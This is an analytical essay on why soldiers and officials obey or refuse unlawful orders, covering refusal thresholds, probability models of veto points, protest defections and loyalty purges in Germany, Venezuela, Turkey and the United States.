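A small change can determine whether an army refuses or obeys. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with a model in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act first. Suppose ten officers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The officer with a threshold of 0 refuses unprompted, which is enough for the officer with a threshold of 1, and so on until all ten have refused. Now suppose the second officer's threshold is 2 instead of 1. The first officer still refuses, but nobody follows, so the other nine obey. A survey would find almost no difference between the two groups.

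Then a court declares the order unlawful, which makes refusing safer and lowers everyone's threshold by one. The two officers who were waiting for two refusals now need only one, so they join the first. With three refusals, the next two officers also refuse, and the rest follow.

The ruling has the most effect if it is public. An officer who learned of it from a private letter would not know whether others had read it, and so could not count on them to act. A vote on live television removes that doubt. The South Korean parliament and Guatemala's Constitutional Court had no troops, but everyone in uniform could assume that everyone else had heard their decisions. Orbach describes a similar effect in Tokyo in February 1936, after junior officers had assassinated several leaders and occupied the city centre. Some senior generals sympathised, and undecided officers had begun to think the rebels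 would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt, and the rebels' support collapsed.

Plotters can use public signals too, by bluffing other officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them. Singh calls this "making a fact", as Sutton (2016) explains in a review. A president attempting a self-coup hardly needs to bluff, because soldiers obey the president every day and expect their colleagues to do the same. This may be one reason self-coups succeed more often than ordinary coups.

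Singh's critics accept much of this but think the theory leaves out too much. Sutton points out that its statistical support rests on two correlations, between coup success and the plotters' rank and between coup success and the outcomes of earlier coups. Generals may succeed more often because other officers believe them, or because they command more troops. Orbach objects that seven of the eight case studies come from Ghana and that beliefs matter more than Singh allows. The emperor's order decided the outcome in Tokyo because Japanese officers regarded him as divine. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized a television station, much as Singh would have advised, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

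The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* describes a case from Singh's own material in which plotters in Ghana in 1967 controlled the message well enough to discourage senior officers from opposing them, but loyal mid-level officers then arrested the plotters. The review also notes that only one of the case studies, on Ghana in 1975, is a self-coup, and describes it as poor evidence for Singh's theory. Applying the theory to soldiers who refuse their own president is therefore partly an extrapolation.

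It also doesn't explain who refuses first. In the example with ten officers, nobody refuses unless at least one of them has a threshold of 0. Such a person presumably acts from conviction or a sense of legal duty, so beliefs matter a great deal for the first few refusals, even if most of the other officers only follow.

### When one refusal is enough

Sometimes an order needs the cooperation of particular people, and any one of them can stop it. Suppose that n people must each do their part and that each refuses with probability p, independently of the others. (In Feaver's model, p was the probability of punishment.) Each person cooperates with probability 1 − p, so all of them cooperate with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one person refuses and blocks the order is

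1 − (1 − p)^n

If an order needs the cooperation of 50 people, and each independently has a 2% chance of refusing, the chance that it fails is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With a refusal rate of 1%, the figure is about 39%, and with 5%, about 92%. This arithmetic underlies the optimists' view that a large state is hard to misuse.

The formula assumes that people decide independently, but officials in one chain of command share superiors, colleagues and legal opinions. Suppose half of all unlawful orders come with a legal opinion so convincing that nobody refuses, and each person has a 4% chance of refusing any other unlawful order. The average refusal rate is still 2%, but the chance that somebody blocks an order falls from 64% to about 44%. Or suppose the 50 people work in ten offices and everyone follows the head of their office. Then only ten people are deciding, and the chance is about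 18%. If all 50 follow one person, it is 2%.

The formula also assumes that the leader can't replace anyone who refuses. Suppose the leader can try one substitute at each step, and the substitute is just as likely to refuse as the original official. A step then fails only if both refuse, which happens once in 2,500 cases, and the chance of blocking the order drops from 64% to about 2%. But finding a substitute takes time, and some people have a signature or skill that nobody else can supply. If the leader replaces nine out of ten refusers in time, the chance of blocking the order is about 10%. With ten independent offices instead of 50 independent people, that chance falls to about 2%.

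Whether officials do better to decide independently or together depends on how easily the leader can replace them. When nobody can take a refuser's place, independent judgment is better because each official is a separate chance of a refusal. Scattered refusals achieve little if replacements are available, so officials then do better to refuse together and leave the leader without substitutes. The Justice Department's leaders threatened to do this in January 2021. In 1973, by contrast, Richardson and Ruckelshaus refused Nixon's order to fire the Watergate special prosecutor, but Bork remained and carried it out.

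Nobody has measured p for a real order, so the formula can help compare situations but can't predict what will happen in one. It can also make a chain look safer than it is. Someone who sorts telegrams without knowing who will read them has a p of zero, and adding a hundred people like that to the chain doesn't make a refusal more likely.

### Defection during mass protests

Most statistical research on refusal concerns soldiers and police facing a protest movement. Political scientists call it defection when these forces openly or passively stop acting for the leader who commands them. Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) compiled 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, nearly all of them attempts to remove a regime, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The study recorded a defection only when forces stopped carrying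 out orders on a large scale, so a few deserters did not count.

In the model of 94 nonviolent campaigns, defection multiplied the ratio of success to failure by about 46. The article describes such campaigns as "forty-six times more likely to succeed", which is easy to misread as a statement about probability. If a campaign has one chance in ten of succeeding, leaving partial successes aside, its ratio of success to failure is 1 to 9. With a defection, the ratio becomes about 46 to 9, or a probability of roughly 84%. An estimate this large from 94 cases deserves some suspicion. In a separate model of 234 campaigns that governments had met with violence, including armed ones, the multiplier was about 4.4. Chenoweth and Stephan's later book reports that defections raise the probability of success by 60 per cent, according to E-International Relations' review, *Why Civil Resistance Works*.

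It is less clear that the defections caused the successes. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded each campaign once, in its peak year, so they could not tell whether soldiers changed sides before or after the campaign began to win. They acknowledge that this design cannot establish causality. If soldiers join whichever side seems to be winning, as Singh's theory holds, some defections result from success. Defection isn't always necessary either, since it occurred in only about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns. Stephan and Chenoweth expected nonviolent campaigns to produce more defections than violent ones, but found no significant difference.

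A large crowd seems to make defection more likely. *Interacting with Security Forces* (Nennstiel, 2025), a research review for people planning nonviolent resistance, cites one analysis in which the largest nonviolent campaigns had about a 60% chance of producing defections, far more than the smallest. Another analysis found that campaigns needed more than 100,000 participants to trigger defections. In interviews with members of security forces and protest strategists, nearly all mentioned crowd size as a reason to hesitate over a crackdown.

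Singh thinks street protests are unlikely to stop a coup that is otherwise succeeding. The two findings may be compatible. A crowd can't defeat an army, but every soldier can see how large the crowd is and knows that the other soldiers see it too. Nennstiel also reports that defections are more common when foreign governments support the protesters and less common when they support the regime, and attributes this to soldiers trying to work out who will win.

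These results come mostly from campaigns against long-standing governments. Many of those campaigns lasted months or years, while Yoon's commanders had one night. Officials asked for tax files or phone records have no crowd outside to influence them. Nennstiel observes that researchers have concentrated on soldiers who change sides and largely neglected quieter forms of disobedience and civilian officials, who do much of the routine work of repression.

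### Conscripts, shared identity and rival forces

Nennstiel concludes from several comparative and statistical studies that conscripts are more likely than professional soldiers to refuse to suppress protesters. Conscripts have no military career to protect, have had less indoctrination, keep more of their friends outside the army, and tend to resemble the population they come from. The evidence is hard to interpret because protesters may consider the type of army they face when deciding whether to act. Cebul and Grewal (2022), in *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*, hypothesise that activists take conscription as a sign that soldiers won't fire, and that nonviolent campaigns are therefore more likely to start in countries with conscript armies. If so, conscript armies face more protests, including some that nobody would have risked against professionals.

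Conscription may not protect democracies from coups at all. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues found no support for the idea that it does in *Martial Origins of Democracy*. This is consistent with the research on protests, because a conscript who would refuse to shoot at a crowd may still be willing to guard a television station during a coup.

Soldiers are less likely to defect when they come from a different ethnic group than the protesters, especially if the government has systematically filled the ranks with one group. Part of the reason is that soldiers from the favoured group know everyone assumes they are loyal, fear what would happen to them under a new government, and so become loyal. Protesters can try to build ties with soldiers by talking to them or bringing them food. A review of many explanations for disobedience, cited by Nennstiel, found that this fraternisation helps predict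 disobedience but is not decisive on its own.

Many leaders keep several armed organisations, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police force, so that each can check the others. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), the political scientist Erica De Bruin found that this makes coups against the leader less likely to succeed, though creating a new force raises the risk of an attempt in the short term. But several quantitative and comparative studies reviewed by Nennstiel found that security forces are more likely to defect during mass protests when they are fragmented, particularly when there are more than two effective organisations and each gets fewer resources. Members of neglected forces resent their treatment, and the government struggles to monitor all the organisations.

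Rival security forces could make refusing an unlawful order either more or less effective. Refusal is more effective if the leader needs every force to carry out the order, because any one of them can block it, and less effective if a single force is enough, because the leader can turn to another. Nennstiel's review mentions a third possibility, in which even a very loyal unit holds back because it expects another force to defend the protesters. Which of these applies depends on the task, so one can infer little about whether a refusal would work from the number of security organisations alone.

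### What the success rate of self-coups measures

John Chin and Joe Wright found that more than four in five self-coup attempts by elected leaders succeed. This doesn't necessarily mean that refusal rarely works, because many of those attempts may have given soldiers little to refuse. Chin and Wright wrote in Asia Times that only about a quarter involved an emergency declaration like Yoon's, and that attacks on opposition parties or interference in elections were much more common. Their 46 cases include Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 election but exclude Evo Morales's removal of term limits in Bolivia, because the courts approved it. Other researchers define self-coups differently, and Goldsmith reports significant discrepancies between the existing datasets.

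The success rate of coups also depends on which failures researchers count. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, the largest registry of coups, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Plotters succeeded in 54% of the coups they launched. If conspiracies count as failures, the rate is 41%. Refusals at the planning stage would show up mainly among the conspiracies. Bolsonaro's plan, which never reached a signed decree, failed at that stage.

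In *When Coups Win*, Capozza (2026) expresses mathematically the point that leaders mostly try when they expect to win. Plotters in the model move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate reflects how much risk they will accept. The model covers coups in general, but a president, who already has power to lose, would presumably wait for better odds. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* offers some support for the model's assumption, finding that the expected chance of success significantly affects whether plotters attempt a coup.

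### The conditions, ranked by evidence

The conditions are listed in order of evidence, strongest first, which isn't necessarily their order of importance. Only the first two have support beyond case histories and theory.

1. Doubt that the leader will win has fairly strong evidence. Singh's interviews and the research on crowds and foreign support all point the same way, and they cover many countries. The main weakness is that a large crowd may also move soldiers to sympathy or frighten them, and the statistics can't separate these motives.

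2. Clear illegality has moderate evidence. The Human Security Lab's experiment found that a reminder of the law made American troops more willing to disobey, but it measured only what they said they would do. In Seoul, General Kwak passed on an order that he later called clearly illegal.

3. A body outside the chain of command has moderate evidence, all of it from cases. A court or parliament can tell every officer at once that an order is unlawful, as in Guatemala, and can investigate what a lone official reports. It may still not be enough, as in Russia in 1993.

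4. Independent legal advice has limited evidence, though Yoon's decree offers an unusually close comparison. The 1st Corps and the Seoul police received opposite advice about it, and each acted in line with the advice it got. Advice can therefore make people more obedient, as John Yoo's opinions did for Stellar Wind.

5. Having several people who know about the order has limited and mixed evidence. More people provide more chances of a refusal, and secrecy helped SHAMROCK survive. But COINTELPRO lasted for years too, although many agents and supervisors knew about parts of it. People who share a secret may need to discuss their doubts before their numbers make any difference.

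6. Expected protection afterwards has weak evidence. It should matter in Feaver's model because it reduces the loss from punishment, and some protest movements have promised soldiers that they would keep their careers or escape prosecution. Those who help to stop a self-coup may not need protection for long, since only one of the leaders in Chin and Wright's data who failed stayed in office for more than a year. Officials who refuse a smaller order usually have to go on working for the leader they defied.

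7. Time to deliberate has the weakest evidence, because it helps both sides. Officers can use it to take advice and find out what their colleagues think. Leaders can use it to find replacements or a new legal opinion, as the Pentagon did after Alberto Mora objected to harsh interrogation.

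## What loyalty purges do to the check

A leader who expects officials to refuse an order can remove them before giving it. In a loyalty purge, a leader removes officials because they might resist, and replaces them with people the leader trusts personally. Political scientists treat this as a form of coup-proofing, which is anything a leader does to reduce the security forces' will or ability to resist.

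### How a purge works

The leader first has to identify the officials likely to object. Few officials announce what they would refuse to do, so the leader relies on indirect signs, such as service under a rival or membership of an organisation the leader distrusts. A leader who relies on these signs will remove many officials who would have obeyed and overlook some who would have refused.

The leader then fills the vacancies. Cohn (2025), in *Trump's Military Purge Spells Trouble for Democracy and Defense*, describes "stacking", in which a leader picks commanders for loyalty over merit. Officers promoted ahead of better-qualified colleagues have an extra reason to obey, because they might lose their posts under a different leader.

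Most officials keep their jobs, but the purge changes their behaviour too. Cohn uses the economist Albert Hirschman's argument that members of a declining organisation can leave, speak up or go along. After a purge, officials know that speaking up ends careers, so they choose between the other two. The political scientist Joseph Wright, interviewed by Gultasli in *Prof. Wright*, says that civil servants often have unions that can sue the government, while soldiers can do little except quit. Those who quit are presumably the ones who object most to the orders, so resignations continue the purge without further effort from the leader.

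If a leader replaces the legal advisers, as the US defense secretary did with the top military lawyers in February 2025, troops may keep trusting that someone has checked whether their orders are legal, even after those checks have stopped. Reporting channels can also become dangerous, because anyone who complains to an inspector or counterintelligence chief loyal to the leader reveals themselves as an objector.

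Finally, a leader can build up a second armed force to watch the first and take over tasks the first might refuse. *Werner von Fritsch Reflects on the Relationship between the SS and the Wehrmacht*, published by German History in Documents and Images, reproduces a note by Fritsch, who commanded the German army from 1934 to 1938. He wrote that almost every senior officer felt spied on by the SS, the Nazi Party's own force. SS men serving in the army had orders to report on their superiors. Fritsch called the SS's growing armed units "living proof of mistrust" towards the army.

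The veto-point formula gives an idea of how much a purge could achieve. It put the chance of a block at about 64% for 50 people who each refuse 2% of the time. If a purge cuts each person's chance of refusing to 0.2%, the figure is

1 − 0.998^50 ≈ 10%

Removals alone would rarely weaken the check much. Suppose the leader replaces three of the 50 people with others who never refuse, and the other 47 stay as they were. The chance of a block falls only from 64% to about 61%. To lower it much further, the purge has to frighten the people who remain, unless the leader knows whom to remove. If three people would each refuse 29% of the time and the other 47 never would, the chance of a block is also 64%, but dismissing those three brings it to zero.

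### Telling a purge from ordinary turnover

Officers retire, terms run out, and new presidents bring their own advisers. George W. Bush declined to give General Peter Pace the customary second term as chairman of the Joint Chiefs without being accused of a purge. Leaders also dismiss people over policy. President Harry Truman removed General Douglas MacArthur in 1951 for publicly opposing the decision to keep the Korean War limited. Civilian control of the military depends on a president's power to do this.

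Legality doesn't settle the matter. Leaders who capture security agencies try to present every appointment and dismissal as lawful, as the Israel Democracy Institute points out, and often the steps really are lawful. Other questions are more useful:

1. Does the stated reason concern something the official did, or what the official might do in future?
2. Did each official get an individual decision, with reasons and a chance to appeal?
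3. Did the leader clear out the posts whose holders can object, such as legal advisers and inspectors, within a short time?
4. Did the successors qualify under the usual rules, or did the leader waive the rules or skip several ranks?
5. Do the officials who remain have to show loyalty to a person or party?

MacArthur was dismissed for his conduct, and his successor, Matthew Ridgway, already commanded the main ground force in Korea. Germany's *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service* of April 1933 (available in translation from German History in Documents and Images) is at the other extreme. It allowed dismissals even when existing law provided no grounds. It covered anyone whose political past gave no guarantee of serving the national state "at all times and without reservation", and it ruled out appeals.

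Few governments write down their intentions so plainly. In most cases the answers are mixed, and the fourth and fifth questions deserve the most weight. A government may have good reasons to remove many people quickly, for example after a coup attempt, but it has fewer good reasons to replace them with friends.

### Germany, 1933 to 1938

The civil service law came into force less than three months after Adolf Hitler became chancellor. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service*, the government removed 420 of the 6,560 judges, prosecutors and ministry officials in the justice system of Prussia, the largest German state, or about 6%. It removed 128 because they were Jewish, 100 as politically unreliable and 192 supposedly to save money. President Paul von Hindenburg had insisted on exempting front-line veterans and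 some others, but the exemptions ended after his death in August 1934.

The other 94% kept their jobs, and there was almost no resistance within the courts. The best-known exception is Lothar Kreyssig, a judge who protested in 1940 against the killing of disabled patients. The justice ministry pushed him into retirement. Fear only partly explains why so few judges resisted. Many had disliked the Weimar Republic, the democracy that Hitler destroyed, and needed little pressure to serve his regime.

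Hitler gained the army's obedience without having to purge it. According to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *Paths Leading to July 20, 1944*, many senior officers shared his goals. Much of the army's leadership welcomed the murders of June 1934, which eliminated the SA, a rival Nazi militia, although the killers also shot two generals. On August 2, 1934, the day Hindenburg died, every soldier swore "unconditional obedience" to Hitler by name. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Military Oaths*, the generals had created this oath themselves, partly to win his favour, though they later said it was Hitler's idea.

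The purge of the army's leadership came more than three years later. On November 5, 1937, Hitler told his military chiefs and foreign minister about his plans for war. War minister Werner von Blomberg, foreign minister Konstantin von Neurath and Fritsch all thought the plans premature, because Britain and France would probably fight and Germany was not ready. Early in 1938 Hitler removed Blomberg, who had married a former prostitute, and Fritsch, whom he falsely accused of homosexuality. On February 4 he announced the departure of 16 senior officers and the transfer of 44 more. He took command of the armed forces himself, as German History in Documents and Images' *Werner von Blomberg, Hermann Göring, Werner von Fritsch, and Adolf Hitler* recounts, and put Walther von Brauchitsch in charge of the army.

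None of these men had objected that the war would be illegal or wrong. Fritsch's note accepted that the army must have a National Socialist basis. Hitler removed people who doubted he would win. The army had already given up its legal and moral objections, so this was the main kind of doubt left.

Some resistance survived, but it shifted from protest to plotting a coup. Ludwig Beck, the chief of the army's General Staff, wrote memos in 1938 against a war over Czechoslovakia, then urged the generals to resign together. According to the City of Wiesbaden, Beck's birthplace, Brauchitsch agreed that such a war would be disastrous, but neither he nor the others would resign. Beck resigned alone in August and joined the plotters. In testimony published by the Nuremberg Trials Project, a witness said Beck had promised them a successor more energetic than himself. That successor, Franz Halder, did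 contact them, but the coup plan lapsed after Britain and France gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia at Munich that September.

Deutschlandmuseum's *Assassination attempt on Hitler* attributes the failure to act between 1938 and 1940 to Hitler's popularity, the officers' reluctance to break their oath and British disbelief. The conspirators exploded a bomb at Hitler's headquarters in July 1944, but it failed to kill him. A few objectors had become conspirators because they could no longer object openly, and it took six years and a losing war before they could mount a serious attempt.

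### Venezuela after 2002

In April 2002, Venezuelan officers and opposition leaders overthrew the elected president, Hugo Chávez. Loyal troops and crowds of his supporters restored him within days. Any government would have removed the officers responsible, but a pollster quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Chavez Replaces Key Military Leaders* said a purge "could cause another revolt". By May, Chávez had reshuffled most of the high command, and up to 100 officers were under investigation. He gave command of an elite tank unit to a loyal colonel in place of a general. An analyst quoted in The Irish Times' *Venezuela’s Chavez purges military after coup* saw this as a sign that Chávez had run out of generals he trusted.

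That October, dissident officers occupied a square in Caracas and called on the armed forces to disobey. They no longer commanded any troops, and the army did not follow them.

After Chávez lost a referendum in December 2007, his government went further, with help from Cuba. *How Cuba Taught Venezuela* (Berwick, 2019) describes two agreements from May 2008 that gave the Cuban military a part in restructuring Venezuela's. They moved the military intelligence service from spying on foreign rivals to watching Venezuela's own soldiers, including senior commanders. A UN fact-finding mission, quoted in the Center for Free Cuba's *Cuba's links to Iran, Venezuela and Russia*, dates the agreements to 2006. Cuba has denied training or controlling Venezuelan troops.

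The renamed service, the DGCIM, placed agents in barracks, some disguised as ordinary soldiers, and tapped officers' phones. It grew from a few hundred agents to at least 1,500. In Feaver's terms, Chávez had raised the probability of detecting disobedience, which deters people whom no purge would have picked out. By 2019 the government was holding at least 200 members of the military, or more than 300 by another count. One was Lieutenant Colonel Igbert Marin, whom officials accused in 2018 of plotting with eight fellow officers. His wife and lawyers say the officers had met for a reunion of academy classmates. They also say that Marin told the defence minister to look at how soldiers were living, and that agents later put a bag of tear gas over Marin's head.

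Under Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, resistance consisted of small plots. The largest came on April 30, 2019, when the opposition leader Juan Guaidó called on the army to rise. Manuel Figuera, who ran the civilian intelligence service, changed sides, but the army did not. Sputnik's *Maduro Expels Dozens of Officers From Venezuela Army After Failed Coup* (2019) lists those Maduro then expelled or demoted, including Figuera, 19 other officers and 35 sergeants. Seventeen years of purges had left Figuera with almost nobody to lead, even though they had not given Maduro an intelligence chief he could rely on.

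The army's loyalty to Maduro himself lasted one day after his fall. US forces captured him on January 3, 2026. The air force did not respond, according to *La purga silenciosa en la Fuerza Armada de Venezuela* (Barraez, 2026), though disloyalty may not be the reason, since a much stronger air force had attacked it by surprise. The next day the defence minister, Vladimir Padrino, went on television to recognise Vice-President Delcy Rodríguez as acting president (*Venezuelan military recognises Maduro's VP Delcy Rodríguez as acting president*, Buenos Aires Times, 2026).

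In March Rodríguez replaced Padrino with Gustavo González López, a former intelligence chief. A retired general told AFP that González López had been aligned with another powerful minister before he sided with Rodríguez. In July she retired 110 generals and admirals and promoted 168 officers to those ranks (Barraez, 2026, *Delcy Rodríguez replicó la fórmula de Maduro y dispara la cúpula militar*). By August only one of the 29 regional defence commanders was still in the post he held before Maduro's capture (Barraez, 2026, *Delcy Rodríguez reconfiguró casi todo el mando militar territorial en Venezuela*).

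It is hard to tell whether this is another purge. The 110 officers had completed the 33 years of service after which officers normally retire, so each retirement has an ordinary explanation. The replacement of 28 regional commanders in seven months is harder to explain that way.

### Turkey after July 2016

On July 15, 2016, part of Turkey's military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and more than 250 people died. The attempt failed within hours. *Turkey's Post-Coup Purges by the Numbers* (Menzilcioglu, 2016) reports that most of the armed forces, police and intelligence services had not supported it. Erdoğan blamed the movement of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States. The movement denied involvement.

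Within days of the failed coup in Turkey, the interior ministry dismissed 8,777 officials, 7,899 of them police, according to *Turkey dismisses almost 9,000 officials after failed coup*. Nobody could have investigated that many people so quickly, so the ministry probably already had names. DW's *Turkey* counted dismissals after one year, and the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s post-coup crackdown, 10 years on* counted them in 2026. The Stockholm group is made up of exiled critics of the government, and the two counts may use different methods.

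| Body | After one year (DW) | After ten years (Stockholm Center for Freedom) |
|---|---|---|
| Police | More than 12,000 | 34,636 |
| Armed forces | More than 8,000 | 26,206 |
| Judges and prosecutors | 3,396 | 4,006 |

The military total includes 150 of the 326 generals and admirals. The government removed most of the judges and prosecutors in the first year, but it kept removing police and soldiers for much longer. That order suited the government, because judges could have heard complaints from the police and soldiers.

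After the 2016 coup attempt, the Turkish government dismissed public employees by listing their names in emergency decrees, mostly without hearings. It treated having an account at a particular bank, sending a child to a Gülen-linked school or using a messaging app called ByLock as evidence of disloyalty. Those dismissed were banned from public service for life. The president or his ministers appointed most members of the special appeals commission, which took five years to decide 127,292 cases and granted 14.1% of them. The government defends the dismissals as necessary for national security, but a bank account is weak evidence that someone took part in the coup attempt.

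The purge changed the judiciary most visibly. In December 2013 police and prosecutors opened corruption investigations into Erdoğan's circle, which he called a Gülenist conspiracy. Nothing comparable has happened since the purge. A purged court can also work against the judges who still try to act as a check. In 2018 lower courts refused to free two journalists after the Constitutional Court ruled in their favour. In 2023 Turkey's highest appeals court rejected a Constitutional Court ruling in favour of the jailed politician Can Atalay and filed a criminal complaint against the judges who had supported it.

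In March 2025, the police detained almost 1,900 people in about a week during protests against the arrest of Ekrem İmamoğlu, Istanbul's mayor and Erdoğan's strongest rival. The purge does not entirely explain this, because the police had also been violent towards protesters in 2013, before it happened. The army has made no known coup attempt since 2016. Open resistance mostly ended inside all three bodies, and the people dismissed took their complaints to the courts. In June 2026, almost ten years after the first decrees, the European Court of Human Rights asked Turkey to respond in a test case on the dismissals.

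### What coup-proofing does to coups, repression and war

The best evidence on rival forces comes from Erica De Bruin. Her article *Preventing Coups d’état* combines data on many countries' security forces with 16 case studies. It concludes that rival forces protect a ruler mainly because soldiers have a reason to resist the coup, and less because the forces are hard to coordinate. But rulers with rival forces don't face fewer coup attempts. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), De Bruin adds that attempts are more likely to escalate into civil war when a country has several armed forces.

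*Trading coups for civil war* (Powell 2014) finds that efforts to prevent coups, known as coup-proofing, increase the risk of civil war. An army weakened by these efforts is less able to put down a rebellion, and Powell's dissertation argues that a leader who fears a coup may tolerate rebels for a while. These relationships are hard to interpret because coup-proofed countries were often unstable to begin with. Powell cites research by Belkin and Schofer showing that regimes at greater risk of a coup have more coup-proofing units.

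Cohn argues that a stacked army is somewhat more likely to obey orders against protesters, partly because soldiers find it easier to hurt people whom they rarely meet and regard as a different group. Cohn calls the evidence on this "social distance" mixed. But in dictatorships, security forces under the ruler's personal control appear more willing to suppress protests, and uprisings against those rulers are less likely to end in democracy.

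Coup-proofing usually makes an army worse at fighting other armies. Officers chosen for loyalty may be incompetent, and they avoid giving the leader bad news. Saddam Hussein was unprepared for the speed of the American advance in 2003 largely because no commander dared to describe the situation to him. However, the damage depends on how deep the purge goes. Hitler removed or reassigned about 60 senior officers in 1938, and his army conquered most of Western Europe two years later. Turkey's armed forces began a ground operation in Syria less than six weeks after the 2016 coup attempt, with much of their leadership in prison. A leader who wants to control protesters at home may also consider a weaker army an acceptable tradeoff.

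Wright calls personal control of the security forces "the single most damaging thing that can happen to a country". It is less clear how well such control predicts democratic breakdown. A report by the think tank CNAS (2023) found that leaders in office caused about 64% of the democratic breakdowns of the 2010s, and coups caused 36%. The report links the trend toward breakdowns caused by incumbents to political parties that exist to serve one leader. Wright concedes that information about security forces is poor. Leaders who take personal control of them have often already weakened the courts and the legislature, so it is hard to isolate what the forces contributed.

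### Where purges fall short

Purges take time unless a crisis gives the ruler an excuse. Hitler waited five years before he removed the army's leaders, and Chávez needed six to turn military intelligence against the officer corps. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) reports that scholars increasingly regard timing as essential, because rulers who reorganise their forces risk retaliation. A failed coup is a convenient moment for a purge, since the most dangerous opponents have exposed themselves and the rest want to look loyal. An elected leader with four years in office and no such crisis has to move faster or take on more risk.

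Replacing the junior ranks is also impractical, because they are too numerous and take years to train. Turkey's government closed its military academies after the 2016 coup attempt and opened a new defence university under closer control. In August 2024, hundreds of its graduates gathered after the official ceremony, raised their swords and swore an older oath to defend a secular and democratic Turkey. The military expelled five of the lieutenants in January 2025. The graduates had entered training years after the purge, so either the new schools had failed to remove the old norm or the students had brought it with them. Junior officers can matter a great deal, as the colonels and lawyers in Seoul did, but they usually see only a small part of a plan.

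Loyalty won through promotions lasts only while the leader can keep rewarding it. Singh's theory that soldiers want to be on the winning side applies to loyalists too, and Padrino and González López both found a new patron quickly. A purge is therefore least reliable for a leader who looks likely to lose power, for instance after a clear election defeat. The weakness of this loyalty protects the public much less against a popular leader early in a term.

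### Rebuilding professional norms

The evidence that a country can restore norms destroyed by a purge comes from a few cases, most of which began with the old regime's collapse. After 1918, Weimar Germany tried to do this by having soldiers swear loyalty to the constitution, and it sought to recruit from a wider range of society. The army's officers never accepted the republic, and the new oath lasted less than 15 years.

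West Germany had more success with the new army it built starting in 1955, ten years after the old one ceased to exist. A board screened applicants for the most senior ranks, the law forbade soldiers to obey criminal orders, and any soldier could complain directly to a parliamentary commissioner. No West German leader ordered troops against parliament, so these safeguards were never tested in that way.

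After Argentina's dictatorship ended in 1983, the new government had to work with the existing officers. Courts convicted members of the junta, and groups of officers revolted four times between 1987 and 1990. Troops obeyed the elected president and crushed the last revolt. When the economy and then the government collapsed in December 2001, the army stayed out of politics.

South Korea's reform began with what looked much like a purge. Within weeks of taking office in 1993, President Kim Young-sam dismissed the army chief of staff and the head of the military's security command. He then removed other members of Hanahoe, a private club of officers around the former dictator Chun Doo-hwan. He removed them suddenly, and more for their membership than for anything each had just done. But the club was itself a network of personal loyalty, and he replaced its members with officers from outside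 it. Courts later convicted Chun of mutiny and treason.

The security command that Chun used to seize power in 1979 survived under new names. In 2024, as the Defense Counterintelligence Command, it received Yoon's orders. Its commander tried to carry them out, but its lawyers resisted.

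## Dismissals in the US armed forces and intelligence agencies

Since January 2025, the Trump administration has removed senior officials from the armed forces, the intelligence agencies, the FBI and the inspector general offices that oversee them. The administration describes the removals as accountability, while critics see a purge. A president may lawfully remove many of these officials, so much of the dispute is about why they were removed, who replaced them and how the removals affected the people who stayed.

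### The generals and admirals

On February 21, 2025, President Trump fired General CQ Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in a social media announcement that thanked him and named Dan Caine, a retired three-star general, to replace him. Brown was about 16 months into a four-year term. Chairmen have fixed terms that overlap presidential elections so that the top officer is not tied to any one president. Some presidents had denied a chairman a second term, but none had fired one, according to Cohn.

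The administration also dismissed Admiral Lisa Franchetti, who led the Navy; General James Slife, the Air Force's second-in-command; and the top military lawyers. Cohn counts three lawyers, although the Navy's top lawyer had reportedly retired some weeks earlier. The table also lists the main military removals since then, and draws partly on Scribner (2026), *All of the top military leaders who have exited under Hegseth*.

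| Post | Holder | Removal or announced exit | Reason given | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the Coast Guard | Linda Fagan | January 2025 | Border security, focus on diversity | Kevin Lunday |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | CQ Brown | February 2025 | None | Dan Caine |
| Head of the Navy | Lisa Franchetti | February 2025 | None | Daryl Caudle |
| Director of the NSA | Timothy Haugh | April 2025 | None | Joshua Rudd, after an acting director |
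| Head of the Air Force | David Allvin | August 2025 | None (officially retired) | Kenneth Wilsbach |
| Director of the Defense Intelligence Agency | Jeffrey Kruse | August 2025 | Loss of confidence | His deputy, as acting director |
| Head of Southern Command | Alvin Holsey | October 2025 | None (officially retired) | Francis Donovan |
| Head of the Army | Randy George | April 2026 | None (officially retired) | Christopher LaNeve, acting |

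Some of the retirements were probably not voluntary. Several news organisations reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told George to step down, more than a year before his term ended. LaNeve had been Hegseth's senior military assistant. Trump nominated him to replace the Army's vice chief, James Mingus, before Mingus announced that he was leaving.

In October 2026 Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the Joint Staff's head of strategy and planning, during a lull in the war with Iran. According to *Hegseth fires top military planner* (Cook, 2026), an anonymous source cited a lack of confidence. Sylvia's predecessor had left a year earlier after months of reported clashes with Hegseth.

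Totals vary because people count different things. ABC News' *Hegseth ousts Army Chief of Staff Gen. Randy George* (2026) counted a dozen or more generals and admirals fired or sidelined. By September, CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out* (2026) counted at least 20 departures, including civilians. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, says Hegseth has ended the careers of "dozens" of officers.

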